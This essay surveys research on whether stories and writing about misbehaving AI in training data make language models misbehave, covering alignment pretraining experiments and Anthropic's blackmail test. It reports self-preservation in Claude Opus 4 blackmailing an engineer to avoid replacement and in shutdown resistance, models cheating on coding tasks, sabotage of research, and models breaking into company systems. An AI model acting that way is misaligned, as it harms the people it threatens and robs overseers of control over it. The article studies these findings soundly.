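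Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Nobody had trained Claude to have this goal, so it almost certainly came from discussions of Bostrom's thought experiment. But the opening words already implied that the model had a secret goal, so it only had to name one.

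Essays could have the same effect as stories. In an earlier experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. If a model can learn a habit from a description, it might learn deception as readily from a paper predicting that AIs will deceive people as from a story about HAL.

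Post-training can also bring out a bad character by accident. Researchers who trained a model to insert security flaws into code without being asked found that it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues think the model had learned to play the kind of character who would write such code. When the training prompts asked for the flawed code, the model did not turn hostile, presumably because it was playing somebody who follows instructions.

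In SciFi-Benchmark, a present-day model made acceptable choices far more often than the machines in the stories did, so models don't simply copy fictional machines.

### Training the same model on different text

The most direct test changes a model's training text and keeps everything else the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each version was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Two versions also received extra documents, about 1% of the total, describing AIs that behaved either badly or well. Other language models wrote these documents in the form of research papers, news reports, science fiction passages and film summaries.

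The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, the model had to decide whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. The extra documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in the questions drawn from textbooks.

| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
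|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI made a large difference, even on questions they did not cover. The documents about badly behaved AI had much less effect, raising the rate of bad choices by six points on the questions they covered and not changing it on the others. A model that chose at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so the model trained on these documents was closer to choosing at random than to consistently choosing badly.

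Removing text about AI also reduced bad choices, but this doesn't show that fiction caused them. The filter removed more than 9% of the documents, including general discussion of AI as well as text about villains such as HAL. The team also trained each version only once because training is so expensive.

All four versions then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about well-behaved AI. The version trained on extra documents about bad AI did better than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit a simple version of the theory. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train bad behaviour out of a model that is already familiar with it.

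In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a model closer to a commercial product, about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good AI, another on as many about bad AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to solve math and coding problems, with no safety training.

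The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice's own questions, though the gaps were smaller. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. The copies did about equally well on average when they had to act on their own, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on documents about good AI behaved better in a blackmail test than the one trained on documents about bad AI, but did worse in a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. OpenAI suspects that documents of either kind may help by making the subject more prominent to the model.

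This result is strong evidence against the idea that stories about bad AI are already making commercial models dangerous. It is weaker evidence against using stories about good AI as a remedy, because OpenAI added the documents at only one stage of training and says it may have used too few.

### Anthropic and the blackmail test

The best-known claim that fiction has corrupted an AI concerns Claude Opus 4. Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company, where it read emails about its replacement and evidence that an engineer responsible was having an affair. Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* that it often threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96%.

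In a May 2026 post on X, Anthropic blamed Claude's "blackmail" behavior on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Ars Technica narrowed this to science fiction in its headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

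Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, which gave it little guidance on what to do when it could send emails by itself. They think it fell back on its earlier training and treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story". In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This suggests that the new name made it less likely to act like the character Anthropic had trained it to be.

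As a remedy, Kutasov's team had a language model write stories about AIs that behave admirably, none specifically about blackmail. Training an experimental model on these stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, models first trained on documents about these principles kept their advantage through later training by reward.

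These experiments support the claim that the blackmail came from the first stage of training, but they are much weaker evidence that science fiction caused it. A remedy can work without identifying the cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that didn't come from a lack of aspirin. Another remedy, training on chats in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, almost eliminated the misbehaviour, though none of the chats showed an AI in trouble. Nobody has trained a Claude model without science fiction to see whether it still blackmails people.

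Models can also learn bad behavior from stories about people, so a model could learn blackmail from crime novels. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When the researchers trained it only on the harmless stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

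The same researchers found that a model picks up more from characters who resemble it. They gave helpful characters one odd habit and dismissive characters another. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. If this also applies to fictional machines, a chatbot would pick up more bad behavior from HAL, who is courteous, than from the Terminator, who hardly speaks. But *Story Imprinting* tested only human characters, in artificial stories added at the end of the models' training.

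### Other reasons a model might misbehave

Rewards during training could produce much of this behaviour even without the stories. If a model earns rewards for completing tasks and can sometimes complete them by cheating, training will teach it to cheat. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to remove training tasks that "incentivize misaligned behaviors".

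Kutasov and colleagues argue that reward did not cause the blackmail, because misbehaviour fell during training by reward. But their tasks rewarded harmless conduct, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that reward success at coding. In OpenAI's experiment, training that rewarded success at coding and mathematics improved behaviour on every conversational test except blackmail. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing a model before and after each kind of reward. Blackmail must come from the training text if it is already common before any reward, and probably does not if it appears only after rewards for success.

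A model might also resist shutdown because staying on helps it reach its goal, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts. In one blackmail transcript, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". This fits the argument, but the argument is widespread online, so the model may have worked it out or repeated it.

Researchers could test whether a model resists shutdown to achieve its goal or to imitate fiction by varying whether staying on is useful. A model that reasons from its goal should accept being replaced by a system that will pursue the same goal better, while a model imitating HAL might resist anyway. Palisade Research found that models resisted shutdown more often when told "you will never run again", according to Slashdot. That seems more like a character afraid of death than a program with a task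 to finish, but it isn't conclusive.

Another test would be to train a model without the stories. The Decoder describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text published before 1931, and suggests that such models could reveal which traits come from the training text. That text predates HAL and Skynet but could still include *Erewhon* and *R.U.R.*, so the test would not fully exclude such stories. Machines can also pursue goals without learning from stories, since programs have learned to win at Go by playing against themselves, without any text.

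The blackmail exercise may itself encourage misbehaviour because it resembles a thriller, with an affair, a deadline and a convenient piece of evidence. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* suggests that a prompt resembling stories about schemers may lead a model to play a schemer. The resemblance was probably deliberate. Willison (2026) reprints a remark by a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Researchers could test whether the drama causes the misbehaviour by replacing the affair with a dull entry in a maintenance log, while keeping the threat of replacement and the chance to prevent it.

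### Forecasts that help to come true

If the effect is real, people who write about dangerous AI may make the danger slightly worse. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responds in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and that if the problem proves serious, companies should clean their data instead of asking everybody to stop discussing AI. The first point is fair for any single story, but it doesn't cover the thousands of stories that share a plot. The second is convincing, because a few companies can change their training data much more easily than the world can stop telling stories.

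The effect could also grow as models improve. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, whose argument appears in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), warns that models may start to classify themselves as superhuman AIs. Text about superhuman AIs seems far more negative than text about chatbots, so a model that behaved well as a chatbot might then follow a worse example.

For the public, the main consequence is that a chatbot's threat is weaker evidence of a hostile goal than it seems. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hostile goal of its own, and that models with such a goal threaten people in 60% of tests. If models without a hostile goal did so in only 3% of tests, a threat would raise the chance of a hostile goal to about 17%. But if they had learned from stories to make threats in 30% of tests, a threat would raise that chance to only about 2%.

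The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell conceded that a model that is only playing a role can still do harm. Blackmail hurts the victim even if the blackmailer got the idea from a novel. A model's polite behaviour can also mislead people. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios.
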